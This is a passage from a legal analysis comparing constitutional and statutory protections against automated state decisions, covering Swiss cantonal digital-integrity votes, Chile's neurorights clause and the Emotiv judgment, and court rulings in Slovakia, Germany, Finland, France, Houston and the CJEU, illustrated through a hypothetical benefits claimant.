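The drafters deliberately left the content of the right to digital integrity vague. An official called the drafting a balancing act between defining digital integrity and leaving room for interpretation, and described the paragraph on sovereignty as declaratory. A Liberal member of the committee expected case law to develop the right, as it has developed other fundamental rights. Alexander Barclay, the canton's delegate for digital policy, who helped draft the text, told Swissinfo that nobody would want a rigid definition while technology changes so fast. The sponsors of the original bill had gone further, writing that they did not intend the article to lead to implementing laws but wanted to mark a large social change in the canton's constitution. The canton's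 data protection commissioner later quoted this passage in an opinion on the République et canton de Genève's website.

It gives Joan little that she did not have before. The *Constitution* of the République et canton de Genève already protected people against misuse of their data in Article 21, so one of the four listed rights repeats the neighbouring article. The right to an offline life is newer, but its meaning is uncertain. Swissinfo interprets it as a guarantee that public services can never become entirely digital. Jacqueline Fehr, a member of Zurich's cantonal government, told her parliament that people in Geneva had mostly understood it as an employee's right to be offline at the weekend. Even on Swissinfo's reading, an official could type Joan's paper form into the system, and the software would still decide.

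The committee also disagreed about whether judges could enforce the clause. One of the officials, Pascal Verniory, said that Swiss courts do not review whether laws are constitutional, so a law could openly violate the article and reduce it to a declaration of intent. A Socialist member replied that Geneva does have such review. Both were partly right. A constitutional chamber in Geneva has been able to annul cantonal laws since 2014, but Article 190 of the federal constitution requires courts to apply federal statutes even when they are unconstitutional. Disability insurance falls under federal law, so Article 21A could not stop the federal parliament from automating Joan's benefit. It could matter for social assistance, which the cantons and municipalities run.

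After Geneva, Neuchâtel's voters approved a constitutional right to digital integrity on 24 November 2024, by 40,817 votes to 3,789 (91.51 per cent), on a turnout of under 29 per cent. According to The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (2024), only one party, the small EDU, called for a no vote. Its president did not oppose better protection online but objected to giving digital integrity the same status as physical and psychological integrity. The cantonal parliament had been more divided, voting 66 to 29 in favour with three abstentions. Swissinfo describes the content of Neuchâtel's clause in the same terms as Geneva's.

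### Zurich and the right not to be judged by a machine

In August 2024 the Pirate Party submitted an initiative in the canton of Zurich with well over the required 6,000 signatures. It listed six rights, including the right "not to be judged by a machine" and the right not to be monitored, measured and analysed (Kantonsrat Zürich, *Antrag der Kommission für Staat und Gemeinden*, 2025). The initiative was a general proposal, so the canton would still have had to draft the constitutional article if voters had accepted it.

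The German verb *beurteilen* means to judge or assess, so it covers more than decisions. Joan's fraud score of 0.91 is an assessment, and the right would have applied to it even if a clerk had afterwards read the whole file and decided for himself. Read literally, the right would also have stopped a canton from using software to mark a multiple-choice test. It had no exceptions and, unlike Article 22, did not allow a statute to authorise automated assessment. The wording was clear enough for a court to apply, but doing so would have halted a good deal of harmless administration.

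Zurich's government rejected the initiative, arguing that existing rights already protected people against the state, that only the federation could regulate dealings between private parties, and that restricting automation would cost considerably more, though it could not yet say how much. The committee that examined the initiative agreed with much of this and unanimously recommended rejecting it. But by eight votes to seven, it also drafted a counterproposal, which the cantonal parliament adopted on 12 May 2025 by 100 votes to 75. Under the counterproposal's last point, a natural person "as a rule" makes decisions that restrict constitutional fundamental rights, and such decisions may not be left exclusively to an algorithm.

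This wording drops assessments and keeps only decisions, so a score alone no longer counts. It covers only decisions that restrict a fundamental right, such as the removal of a child or a police measure against a suspect, but not necessarily a stopped benefit. The Swiss constitution guarantees people in need the means for a decent life, but an allowance above that minimum is mostly a matter of statute. A court might well find that the agency had not restricted Joan's fundamental rights unless the loss left her destitute. "As a rule" allows exceptions without specifying who may make them. "Not exclusively" could cause the same problem that the EU has had with "solely", because an agency could cite a clerk who presses "confirm" as human involvement.

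The sponsors seem to have expected more from the text than it would have delivered. In the debate recorded in Kantonsrat Zürich's *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025), the Green member Benjamin Krähenmann said that a human should *always* make the final decision. The Social Democrat Nicola Yuste said that, as far as she knew, no authority in the canton yet left decisions entirely to an algorithm, and that the purpose was to draw a red line in advance. Gabriel Mäder of the Green Liberals had a more pressing reason, complaining that the canton still had no consistent procedure for checking AI systems. In 2021 the government had named child protection, maintenance support and criminal prosecution among the fields where it saw great potential for AI.

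Supporters expected to win. Krähenmann pointed to the majorities in Geneva and Neuchâtel and predicted a crushing defeat for the parties that opposed the counterproposal. On 30 November 2025 voters rejected both texts, the initiative by 74.61 per cent and the counterproposal by 55.63 per cent, according to the University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025). Turnout was about 46 per cent. In a separate question on which text should prevail if both passed, 72.06 per cent chose the counterproposal.

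One can only guess why Zurich voted so differently. The government opposed both texts, whereas the parties in Geneva and Neuchâtel had been almost unanimous in support. The Zurich texts also bundled the clause on algorithms with rights to offline services and against surveillance, so it is unclear how voters would have judged it alone. One simple explanation for all three votes is that Geneva's clause required almost nothing definite of the administration, which gave nobody much reason to oppose it, while Zurich's texts would have imposed duties on officials that opponents could put a cost on. If so, Geneva's 94 per cent majority is weak evidence that voters would support a binding rule on human decisions.

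The government confirmed both rejections on 17 December 2025 (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse*, 2025). Without a mandate to draft a constitutional article, the canton had only ordinary legislation, mainly its information and data protection act, which the same committee had been rewriting while it considered the initiative. Elsewhere, about forty members of Vaud's parliament had proposed a clause in January 2023, and the Pirate Party had begun collecting signatures for a proposal in Zug in March 2024.

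### Whether older rights are enough

Swiss sceptics of a right to digital integrity have reasonable arguments. Pascal Mahon, a law professor at Neuchâtel, thinks that Article 10 of the federal constitution, which protects life and personal freedom, already covers violations of digital integrity. The federal parliament rejected a motion for a national clause in 2023, and one of its members, Damien Cottier, called such a right "more symbolic than useful". In Zurich, Isabel Garcia of the liberal FDP warned of a patchwork of cantonal digital rights. Several speakers feared that voters would expect the right to protect them from private companies, which no canton can do.

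Fehr argued that legislators have to weigh rights against each other and that a right without exceptions prevents this. Her example was the right to be forgotten. Switzerland could reconstruct how its authorities had once forcibly placed people in institutions only because archives had kept the files, and an absolute right to erasure would have destroyed the evidence that victims needed. She left open whether a more flexible clause would help legislators and told the members that either view was reasonable.

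Supporters answer in two ways. Florence Guillaume, Mahon's colleague at Neuchâtel, holds that the digital world has its own dynamics, especially for reputation, identity and data, so extending older rights to it is not enough. Mäder said that a right in the small print of a long statute goes unnoticed, while one in the constitution gives a clear signal to officials and courts. Barclay likewise expects a constitutional right to change attitudes in a way an ordinary law might not.

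The sceptics are probably right about data misuse, and Geneva's two neighbouring articles support their view. Their case is weaker on automated decisions, because Article 10 does not settle whether a person or a program should decide. One opponent in Zurich pointed to the revised federal data protection act, which lets people request human review of an automated decision. But that act applies to federal bodies and private parties, not to cantonal authorities. Zurich's clause would therefore have added a constitutional protection that neither the older rights nor the federal act provided, at least for the decisions it covered. Geneva's clause does not provide that protection either.

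There is no clear example yet of a judgment in which a digital integrity clause decided the outcome, so case law has not shown whether such clauses add anything in practice. The nearest is a Geneva case about an app that records police officers' locations. The police kept the data for 100 days, the cantonal data protection commissioner recommended 24 hours, and two police associations and their presidents went to court. In *ATA/422/2024* (2024), the Cour de justice de Genève found that the authorities had violated the officers' right to be heard by changing the rules without consulting them, although the court proceedings had since repaired the fault.

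On privacy, the judges set out the federal constitution's rights to personal freedom and private life, Article 8 of the European Convention and the canton's data protection act, which already require a legal basis, a public interest and proportionate means. The case is an imperfect test of Article 21A, because the authorities took the disputed decision on 8 June 2023, ten days before the vote. It still shows how much judges can do with the older rights when the complaint is about data. A claimant who accepted that her data were accurate and lawful, and objected only that no person had decided her case, would test the new clause much better.

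### Greece's proposal on AI

Greece may become the first EU country to mention AI by name in its constitution. In May 2026 Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis presented a constitutional revision covering dozens of subjects, from postal voting to retroactive taxes. According to Newsday, the proposed clause requires that AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", with its risks reduced and its benefits "fully realized". Evripidis Stylianidis, the government's lead lawmaker on the revision, called the clause a long-term guardrail.

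Article 110 of the Greek constitution requires two parliaments, with an election between them, to complete a revision. The first decides which provisions need revising, in two votes at least a month apart, and the second adopts the new text. If three fifths of all members (180 of 300) support revising a provision in the first parliament, an absolute majority of 151 is enough in the second. If only an absolute majority supports it in the first, the second needs three fifths. A governing party with a narrow majority therefore needs opposition votes in one of the two parliaments. The second parliament can also change the wording.

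*Greek prime minister pushes for constitutional reform* (Papadopoulos, 2026) reports that in late July parliament was debating the revision and the government had submitted proposals on 33 articles. The clause on AI still had to pass the votes in that parliament and, after an election, a vote in the next.

Konstantinos Komaitis, a digital governance specialist at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argued in To Vima that a vague constitutional reference to AI would be a symbolic gesture. He reasons that constitutions exist to limit power, and that software now helps to determine welfare eligibility, tax enforcement and policing. He wants enforceable duties that would let citizens challenge any decision AI has influenced and keep named humans legally responsible for it. He also wants the state to open its systems to independent audit and act against bias before it does harm. He says automation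 should never override human judgement in life-altering decisions.

The government's wording contains none of these duties. Its grammatical subject is artificial intelligence, which cannot have legal duties, and it does not name the authority or company responsible for making AI serve people. Greek judges would have the power to enforce the clause, since Article 93 of the constitution forbids every court to apply an unconstitutional statute, but they would have no test for deciding whether a statute violates it. Joan could argue that a system that stops her money because of a stranger's wages does not serve her freedom. The ministry could reply that catching fraud serves the prosperity of society and that the constitution now requires the ministry to realise the benefits of AI in full. The clause would support the ministry's argument as much as hers, and in a budget crisis perhaps more.

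The clause could still have some effect. A court that already wanted to protect Joan could cite it alongside human dignity, which Article 2 of the Greek constitution protects and Article 110 shields from any revision. But the ruling would rest mainly on Article 2.

### A draft right for Europe

In his 2021 book *Jeder Mensch* ("Every Person"), the German novelist and former defence lawyer Ferdinand von Schirach proposed six new fundamental rights for the EU. The third would give everyone the right to expect that algorithms burdening them are transparent, verifiable and fair, and would require a human to take essential decisions.

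Unlike Article 22, the draft would not let a statute authorise exceptions. It would also cover both companies and ministries, since it does not limit who owes the duty. But it is so brief that judges would have to work out which decisions are essential. Stopping a disability benefit surely is and refusing a phone contract for 10 euros a month probably is not, but many decisions fall in between, from parking permits to tax assessments. Judges would also have to decide whether a clerk who confirms 400 files a day has taken 400 decisions.

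Von Schirach's sixth article would let anyone sue in the European courts over systematic violations of the new rights. Joan could not use it to challenge a single mistaken match. She would first have to find other claimants whose payments had stopped in the same way and show that the agency had made a practice of it.

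## Neurorights and automated decisions

Von Schirach's draft covers any algorithm that burdens a person, while neurorights cover only the brain and the data drawn from it. Supporters of neurorights fear that devices that record or stimulate brain activity will let companies and governments read or alter people's minds. In 2021, Chile became the first country to add a neurorights clause to its constitution. The clause matters to an agency that uses brain data but hardly affects one that works from payroll records.

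### What the rights cover

Two groups proposed lists of neurorights in 2017. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, named four. Cognitive liberty is control over one's own mental processes, including the freedom to refuse neurotechnology. Mental privacy protects information about a person's brain that a device has recorded, wherever that information ends up. Mental integrity is violated only when someone directly accesses and manipulates neural signals without consent and causes physical or psychological harm. Psychological continuity protects against unwanted changes to personality or preferences, even when they cause no such harm.

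The other group formed around Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University. The Neurorights Foundation, which he co-founded, promotes five rights. *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection* lists them as mental privacy, free will, personal identity, protection from bias, and fair access to technology that enhances the mind. According to *Cognitive frontiers* (2025), protection from bias means keeping technologies free from embedded prejudices. Ienca and Andorno propose no equivalent right.

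Joan Pettifer's headband, which tracks her fatigue, shows how these rights differ. If the maker sold her readings to an insurer, it would violate her mental privacy. If the headband could also stimulate her brain, and a hacker turned up the current until she fell ill, the hacker would violate her mental integrity. If the software had learned from young men and underrated fatigue in women of her age, she could complain of bias, even if she had gladly shared her data. The right to digital integrity in the Swiss cantons is broader than any of these.

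### Chile's clause

Guido Girardi, the senator behind the Chilean reform, brought in Yuste to testify and advise on the drafting. According to *Chile’s 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* (2026), the reform won unanimous parliamentary support in December 2020. In October 2021, Law 21.383 added a paragraph to Article 19(1) of the constitution. It requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect life and physical and psychological integrity. It also requires a statute to regulate the use of technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it.

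The text does not mention neurorights or prohibit anything specific, but its sentence on the brain requires the legislature to write a law. A bill to do so, which would define neurodata and limit research and commercial uses, began its passage alongside the amendment and was still stalled in September 2026. Amending this chapter of the constitution required two thirds of both houses at the time, a larger majority than the bill needs. Legislators evidently agreed more readily on protecting the brain than on what that protection involves.

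Claimants benefit more from the clause's position in the constitution than from its wording. Article 20 lets people who face a threat to certain rights, including those in Article 19(1), go straight to a court of appeal, which may order whatever measures it considers necessary. People can also bring this "protection action" against private companies, which Geneva's clause does not bind.

### The Emotiv judgment

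Girardi, by then a former senator, brought the first case himself. He bought an Insight, a wireless headset that records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, from the San Francisco company Emotiv. The headset arrived on 21 March 2022. He accepted the company's terms when he opened an account in its cloud, and again when he installed its software. Because he had chosen the free licence, he could not export his recordings, which Emotiv stored.

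He complained of risks such as hacking, re-identification and commercial reuse, and objected that Emotiv kept brain data for research even after users closed their accounts. He wanted the company to delete his data, rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users and stop selling the headset until it did. Emotiv replied that he had consented, that he had never asked it to delete anything, and that the risks he described were hypothetical and common to every online service. It added that its research data were anonymous and therefore only statistics, which Chile's data protection law does not cover.

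The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected his action in May 2023, finding no concrete threat to his rights. The judges still ordered Emotiv to delete the data within 15 days because the company was willing to do so, according to Pino Pino's *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”* (2025).

On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court of Chile (2023) reversed that decision. The judges began with the new paragraph of Article 19, which they called a direct mandate of protection, and cited several international texts on science and human rights. But they took their main rule from Law 20.120, an ordinary statute on scientific research on human beings, which requires express consent to the particular research. They held that accepting a product's terms as a customer was not such consent, and that Emotiv could not avoid the requirement by anonymizing the data.

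The judges also held that the authorities should examine such technology before anyone sells it in Chile. They found that Emotiv had violated psychological integrity under Article 19(1) and privacy under Article 19(4) by marketing the headset without that examination. The judges told the public health institute and the customs service to evaluate the device, and ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data. They did not suspend sales or dictate a new privacy policy.

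The new clause seems to have added very little to this result. The lower court had already ordered the deletion. Article 19(1) protected psychological integrity before the amendment, Article 19(4) had expressly protected personal data since 2018, and the consent rule came from a statute. Pino Pino concludes that the judges mentioned the clause without interpreting or using it, and that the case was really about data protection. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024), in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, call the judgment groundbreaking, but they too regret that the judges did not explain on what basis the constitution protects brain data.

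A protection action normally requires a concrete injury or threat, and Pino Pino suspects that the amendment is why the Supreme Court heard Girardi's case without one.

Bravo (2024) sees a drawback to that willingness. The health institute and the health ministry had both reported that the headset needed no authorisation for sale. The judges overrode them without identifying an error in their assessment, and treated the headset, a consumer gadget that Bravo compares to a smartwatch, as a device for biomedical research. He argues that judges in an emergency procedure should not rewrite market rules. The customs service had found one irregularity, a missing import certificate, but that hardly required a constitutional ruling.

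### Brazil, the United States and UNESCO

The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul added neurorights to its constitution on 20 December 2023, according to the Neurorights Foundation's *Neurorights in Brazil*. That July, the foundation and the state's vice-governor had discussed a separate proposal to amend Brazil's national constitution.

That national proposal, PEC 29, has stalled. Twenty-seven senators signed it in June 2023, exactly the third of the Senate needed to introduce a constitutional amendment. Senado Federal's *Proposta de Emenda à Constituição n° 29, de 2023* (2023) records that it went to the constitution and justice committee that month to wait for a rapporteur. Moreira and Vilaça (2026), in *Neurorights*, found it still under consideration on 7 April 2026, along with two ordinary bills.

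PEC 29 would protect "algorithmic transparency" as well as mental integrity. Transparency could help Joan, because software that stops benefits is an algorithm even if it uses no brain data. Brazil's data protection law already lets people request a review of an automated decision, but it does not require a person to do the review.

In the United States, protection has come through state statutes. Kiesow Cortez (2025) compares three that define neural data, in Colorado, California and Montana, and Connecticut has since added its own. California's law lets consumers see and delete their neural data and restrict its use (Tech Policy Press, *Neural Data and Consumer Privacy*). It is also slightly entrenched, because voters approved the present form of the underlying privacy act in 2020 and the legislature can amend it only in ways that further its purposes. But the California and Colorado acts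 mainly regulate businesses, so they would do little to restrain a state agency.

Yaeger (2026) finds that these laws offer weak protection against mental manipulation and considers a Minnesota bill, S.F. 1240, a fuller model, though it may conflict with constitutional protection of free speech. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) reported in May that a federal bill on neural data had not advanced and probably would not in an election year, leaving the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices as the remaining federal protection. The law firm also cites a 2024 survey by the Neurorights Foundation in which 29 of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies appeared to have no meaningful limits on access to users' neural data.

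UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warns against employers using the technology to monitor workers. A UNESCO recommendation does not bind states as a treaty would. UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit a recommendation to their competent authorities within a year, but not to legislate, and nobody can sue an agency for ignoring one.

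### Brain readings and payroll records

Suppose Joan's benefits agency obtains the readings from her headband, and its software concludes that she is less tired than she claims and stops her payment. In Chile, she could object that the agency had used information from her brain activity, and go straight to a court of appeal. She could also rely on the reasoning in Emotiv, because she agreed to let a company track her fatigue but not to let the state check up on her. The judges would have to extend a rule about research to benefits decisions, but they could well order the agency to delete the readings, and its decision would then have no basis.

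However, she would have the same complaint if a conscientious official had studied the readings and decided the case himself. Mental privacy limits what the state may learn about her, no matter who makes the decision. If she had given specific consent to this use, software could stop her payment without violating her mental privacy, even with no human involved.

The right is not absolute either. Paul Root Wolpe, an American bioethicist, thinks the state should never probe a person's mind against their will, even with a court order. Ienca and Andorno disagree, and see reasons to allow compulsory scans under a warrant when police reasonably suspect a serious crime.

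States might want brain data for decisions much more serious than Joan's. Ienca and Andorno describe a study in which researchers scanned the brains of 96 male prisoners during quick decision tasks and followed the men for four years after release. Those with low activity in a region associated with decision-making had more than double the risk of reoffending. Ienca and Andorno think such scans need far more work before courts rely on them, and that courts should then use them only to supplement existing methods. If a parole board adopted them, mental privacy would bear on whether it could scan a prisoner without consent, but not on how much weight it should give the score or whether a member had to look at anything else. Article 22 GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment deal with those questions.

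In Joan's actual case, the agency matched a name and a birthday with a payroll record. No device recorded her brain activity, so the right to mental privacy does not apply. Losing the money may cause her serious distress, but nobody manipulated her neural signals, so the agency did not violate her mental integrity in Ienca and Andorno's sense.

American definitions have the same limit. *State of Mind* (Issar, Shugrue and Houghtlin, 2026) describes neural data as information that comes directly from measuring nervous system activity, and California expressly excludes anything inferred from other kinds of data. An agency could therefore estimate a claimant's depression from her spelling mistakes and the times she sends messages, and perhaps learn more about her mind than the headband would show, without holding any neural data.

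The right to protection from bias comes closer to covering ordinary records, because a fraud score can be biased even when no sensor is involved. But its supporters designed it for neurotechnology, Chile's clause omits it, and Joan's problem is mistaken identity rather than bias. The clause's opening words might help her more, since they require technology to serve people, and payroll software is technology. But they give a court no clearer test than the Greek proposal on AI does.

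Chile's new data protection act, published in December 2024, fits her complaint better. It includes a right, modelled on Article 22, against solely automated decisions. Chile thus protects brain activity in its constitution but deals with automated decisions in an ordinary statute.

### Objections to neurorights

*Novel Neurorights* (Bublitz 2022) argues that states should not adopt the rights proposed by the Yuste group and that lobbying for them should stop. Bublitz thinks that creating new human rights too freely devalues existing ones, and that the proposal wrongly treats the brain as legally exceptional and as the essence of the person. He would develop existing rights instead. The example of the agency that infers depression from spelling mistakes gives some support to his point about exceptionalism. If the harm lies in exposing a claimant's state of mind, it is odd to protect her only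 when the agency used electrodes.

Yuste told Spichak (2025), in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, that some of the criticism is "poorly informed". Ienca gives a more useful reply in *On Neurorights* (2021). He accepts that neurorights may be evolving interpretations of older rights and need not all be new, which concedes much of Bublitz's case. Moreira and Vilaça answer the rest by pointing out that a legislature could set the limits of the protection in advance, whereas people learn them one lawsuit at a time if judges must derive the protection from general clauses. This is a good argument for legislation but a weaker one for a clause like Chile's, which left the limits to a bill that has not passed.

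In 2022, Joseph Fins, an American physician and ethicist, raised a more practical objection to Chile's reform, arguing that it treats neurorights mainly as a right to be left alone. He works with patients in a minimally conscious state, who show intermittent signs of awareness but cannot reliably communicate. Because these patients cannot consent to an implant or a scan, strict non-interference could deny them technology that might restore their ability to communicate and make their own decisions. Fins wants the law to support people's capabilities as well as protect them from intrusion.

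A 2012 Chilean act on patients' rights barred people with a mental or intellectual disability from scientific research if they could not express their will. *Neurorights in the Constitution* (2024) warns that overprotective laws harm medical research in Chile, and that the amendment's vague concepts could add to the harm. The Emotiv judgment could also make old brain recordings hard to reuse, because it requires specific consent even for anonymous data.

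So far, though, the harm from the neurorights clause itself is only a prediction. The clause does not ban treatment or research, and it leaves the conditions to a statute. That statute could let a relative or guardian consent for a patient who cannot, as Law 20.120, the research act in the Emotiv case, already does in principle. It could also fund access to devices, which would meet part of Fins's objection. While the bill remains stalled, Chilean doctors have a constitutional duty of special care for the brain but no statute that explains what the duty requires.

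## How courts derive human control from older clauses

Courts have so far decided very little under the newer clauses on brain data and digital integrity. The constitutional limits agencies face come mostly from general clauses on privacy, legality or due process, written without software in mind, including one from 1789 and another from 1868. Pollicino (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law*, asks whether such guarantees can still constrain power once AI shapes what people can see and contest. Judges have mostly assumed that they can, but have derived quite different requirements from them. Some require a statute before the software runs, some an explanation, and some a check by a person, while others rule out systems that rewrite their own rules. What Joan Pettifer gains depends on which of these requirements her judges adopt.

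### A statute before the software

A Slovak law required businesses to send every till receipt to the tax authority in real time through a system called eKasa. The authority combined the receipts with other data, used software to pick out risky businesses, and gave its inspectors the list. The law did not mention risk scoring. On 10 November 2021, in case PL. ÚS 25/2019, the Slovak Constitutional Court held that this was unconstitutional.

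The Slovak Constitutional Court relied on Articles 19(3) and 22(1) of the constitution, which protect personal data. It read into them a right to informational self-determination, roughly a person's control over what others do with information about them. According to the translation in husovec.eu's *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making*, the court held that software which assesses a person interferes with this right even if nothing happens to the person afterwards. Under Article 13(2), only a statute can limit a fundamental right, so a manager at the tax authority had no power to introduce the scoring, however useful it was.

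This reasoning avoids the question that took up much of SCHUFA, whether a score is already a decision. In Slovakia, Joan's agency would need a statute providing for fraud scores, even if a careful clerk decided every case. The judges also noted that these two articles are not always limited to natural persons, so they may protect a firm, which Article 22 GDPR never does. They also gave a reason unrelated to privacy for requiring parliament to legislate. Officials often fail to correct the software's output, so the choice to use it largely settles the outcome, and the public should be able to debate that choice.

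The judges required the legislature to include three kinds of safeguards when authorising such software. People must be able to find out that software has assessed them, and an agency that buys its system from a company cannot invoke trade secrecy. Independent bodies must supervise the system before and after it goes live, for instance through audits, samples of decisions and error statistics. Individuals must have an effective way to challenge mistakes before an authority that can order the agency to correct the system or, as a last resort, to stop using it.

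The judges were most original on supervision. They thought that data protection law relies too heavily on individual complaints, and that individuals cannot be expected to keep correcting the administration's systematic faults. In Joan's case, an auditor who checked 200 stopped payments before the payroll link went live might have found several people who shared a name and birthday with a stranger, without any of them having to write a letter. But the list does not require an official to decide each case. The legislature may instead choose an appeal, a right to correct the data, or access to the logic of the decision.

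Besides ruling on the scoring, the judges also found the provision on a unique identifier for the buyer unconstitutional, according to the University of Antwerp's summary. The ruling has had less effect on later legislation. Jančát (2025) reports in *Automation of Processes in Public Administration in Selected Member States* that Slovakia still had no law on fully automated administrative decisions in 2025, although the tax administration had by then also acquired AIS-R, a machine-learning system that assesses the risk of VAT fraud.

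The same difficulty has arisen in Germany since 2023, where legislatures did act. Hesse and Hamburg already had statutes that let the police run automated analyses across their stored data, and Hesse was using software from the American company Palantir. In February 2023, in case 1 BvR 1547/19, the Federal Constitutional Court (2023) held that the authorisations were too broad. The court again relied on the right to informational self-determination, which German judges had derived in 1983 from the general right of personality and human dignity in Articles 2(1) and 1(1) of the Basic Law. According to its press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the court struck down the provisions on preventing criminal acts.

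The judges reasoned from proportionality. Linking old files can produce new knowledge about a person, so the analysis intrudes on privacy separately from the original collection of the data. The more data the police may use, and the more open-ended the methods, the more serious and concrete the danger must be to justify the analysis. The legislature itself must set the basic limits on data and methods. It may leave technical detail to the police, but only if they set general criteria in advance, document them reliably and publish them, so that data protection officers can check police practice against them.

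The demand for a statute has since produced a wide variety of new federal and state rules, which Bäuerle (2026) describes in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*. Two of them already face constitutional complaints. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), the litigation group behind the 2023 case, is challenging the rules of Bavaria and, once more, Hesse. The judges had explained in detail how a legislature can make the analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which databases go into it. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, cannot see why legislatures use this advice so little. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, argues that bills to give the same tools to the federal criminal police and the Federal Police leave questions of discrimination, human control and legal protection unanswered. Human control under the new statutes is also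 still in dispute.

Finland reached a stricter result without a judgment, because it has no constitutional court. Its parliament's Constitutional Law Committee examines bills before they pass, with the help of constitutional scholars, and parliament treats the Committee's opinions as binding in practice. In 2018 and 2019 the Committee considered bills that would have let particular agencies, including the immigration service, automate decisions. It relied on Section 2 of the constitution, which requires public power to rest on an Act of Parliament, Section 21, which entitles everyone to good administration, and Section 118, which makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their official acts. Under Section 118, if software unlawfully refuses a residence permit, it must be possible to identify the official responsible. The Committee asked the government to prepare general legislation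 instead of settling the matter one agency at a time.

The resulting law took effect in May 2023. An agency may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual consideration or an official has already considered it. The software must apply rules that people wrote in advance. Anyone whose application the software has not simply granted must be able to ask for human review. In Finland, Joan's agency would have to argue that a match on name and birthday left nothing to consider, which would be hard to defend because people with common surnames can share both.

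Section 118 is unusual among these clauses because it concerns officials and does not depend on anyone's data or privacy. In *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, Nicklas (2026) makes the related argument that German ministers must answer to parliament for what the police do, and cannot do so if they do not know enough about the software officers use. An argument from responsibility would cover Joan even if all the data about her were accurate and lawfully held, where arguments from data protection tend not to apply.

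### Reasons a person can check

In 2018 the French parliament widened the exception that lets agencies base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. Senators challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court. They argued that officials would stop weighing each person's situation and no longer know which rules they had applied. They invoked Article 16 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, under which a society that does not guarantee rights has no constitution, and Article 21 of the current constitution, which gives the prime minister the power to make regulations. They reasoned that if an algorithm could write its own rules, the administration would have handed that power to a machine.

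In decision 2018-765 DC the judges upheld the law, reasoning that the administration had not given up any power because the algorithm could only apply rules and criteria that the agency had defined in advance. They then listed the protections that made automation acceptable. The agency must state on the decision that an algorithm produced it, and must disclose the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If secrecy prevents that disclosure, the agency may not rely on the algorithm alone. When someone appeals within the administration, the agency must decide again without relying exclusively on the algorithm, and a court can later require the agency to disclose the algorithm's characteristics. The algorithm also may not be the only basis for a decision if it processes sensitive data, such as health data.

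A French claimant in Joan's position could make good use of this. The agency could not let the software decide alone if it kept the matching rule secret or if the processing drew on her diagnosis. Her claim would be weakest on timing, as it was under SCHUFA, because a person reconsiders the decision only after the payment has stopped.

The right to an explanation was central to the Houston teachers' case. The city's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the company SAS that compares pupils' progress in tests with their expected progress and attributes the difference to the teacher. The district used low scores to end contracts. Teachers received their scores but not the code or data needed to recompute them, because SAS treated its method as a trade secret. Because a teacher's protected job counts as property, their union sued under the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in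 1868, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law.

In May 2017 Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, refused to dismiss the due process claim. Errors in data entry or in the code could make a score wrong, and teachers had no meaningful way to discover them. The district admitted that it would not promptly correct a wrong score, because doing so could change other teachers' scores. If the teachers won, the remedy would be for the district to give up the policy, and SAS could keep its code secret. The parties settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

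The union also argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for dismissal, but Smith rejected this because the constitution lets governments use fairly blunt tools. Due process thus gave the teachers a right to check their scores, but no right to reliable scores or to human judgement instead. That might be enough for Joan, who could refute her score with one payroll record, but a Houston teacher would have needed the results of thousands of other teachers' pupils.

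### A person free to disagree

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to a unit in each member state, which compares them with police databases and with criteria meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and the CJEU ruled on the case (C-817/19) in June 2022. Thönnes and Vavoula (2023) describe the ruling as already a landmark in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains*. The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly, in light of the Charter's rights to private life, data protection, non-discrimination and an effective remedy (Articles 7, 8, 21 and 47).

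The judges had evidence that human checks mattered. In 2018 and 2019, when officials individually reviewed the people the system had flagged, at least five out of six turned out to be false matches. The directive already forbade authorities to take a decision against a passenger based only on an automated hit. The judges added that states must give reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a hit is right and whether the system discriminates, and that reviewers must document their work. If the official's result differs from the machine's, the authorities must prefer the official's. In a lawsuit, the court and normally also the passenger must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs applied them.

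This ruling requires more of the reviewer than any other discussed here. A clerk who confirms 400 files a day would clearly fail its standard. It also addresses the diligent clerk who trusts the system's output too much, since written criteria would require him to compare the social security numbers before accepting a match. However, the judgment interprets a directive about air travel, so a benefits claimant could rely on it only by analogy.

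Before the Paris Olympics, the French parliament allowed an experiment in which software analyses images from street cameras and drones to detect certain events in crowds. The aim was to prevent terrorism and serious threats to people's safety. Members of parliament objected, among other things, that analysis without human intervention offended human dignity. In decision 2023-850 DC, the Conseil constitutionnel dismissed that objection in a single sentence and examined the law mainly under the right to private life, which it derives from the word "liberty" in Article 2 of the 1789 Declaration. It reasoned that automated analysis greatly increases what the police can extract from the same images, so the law had to contain special safeguards.

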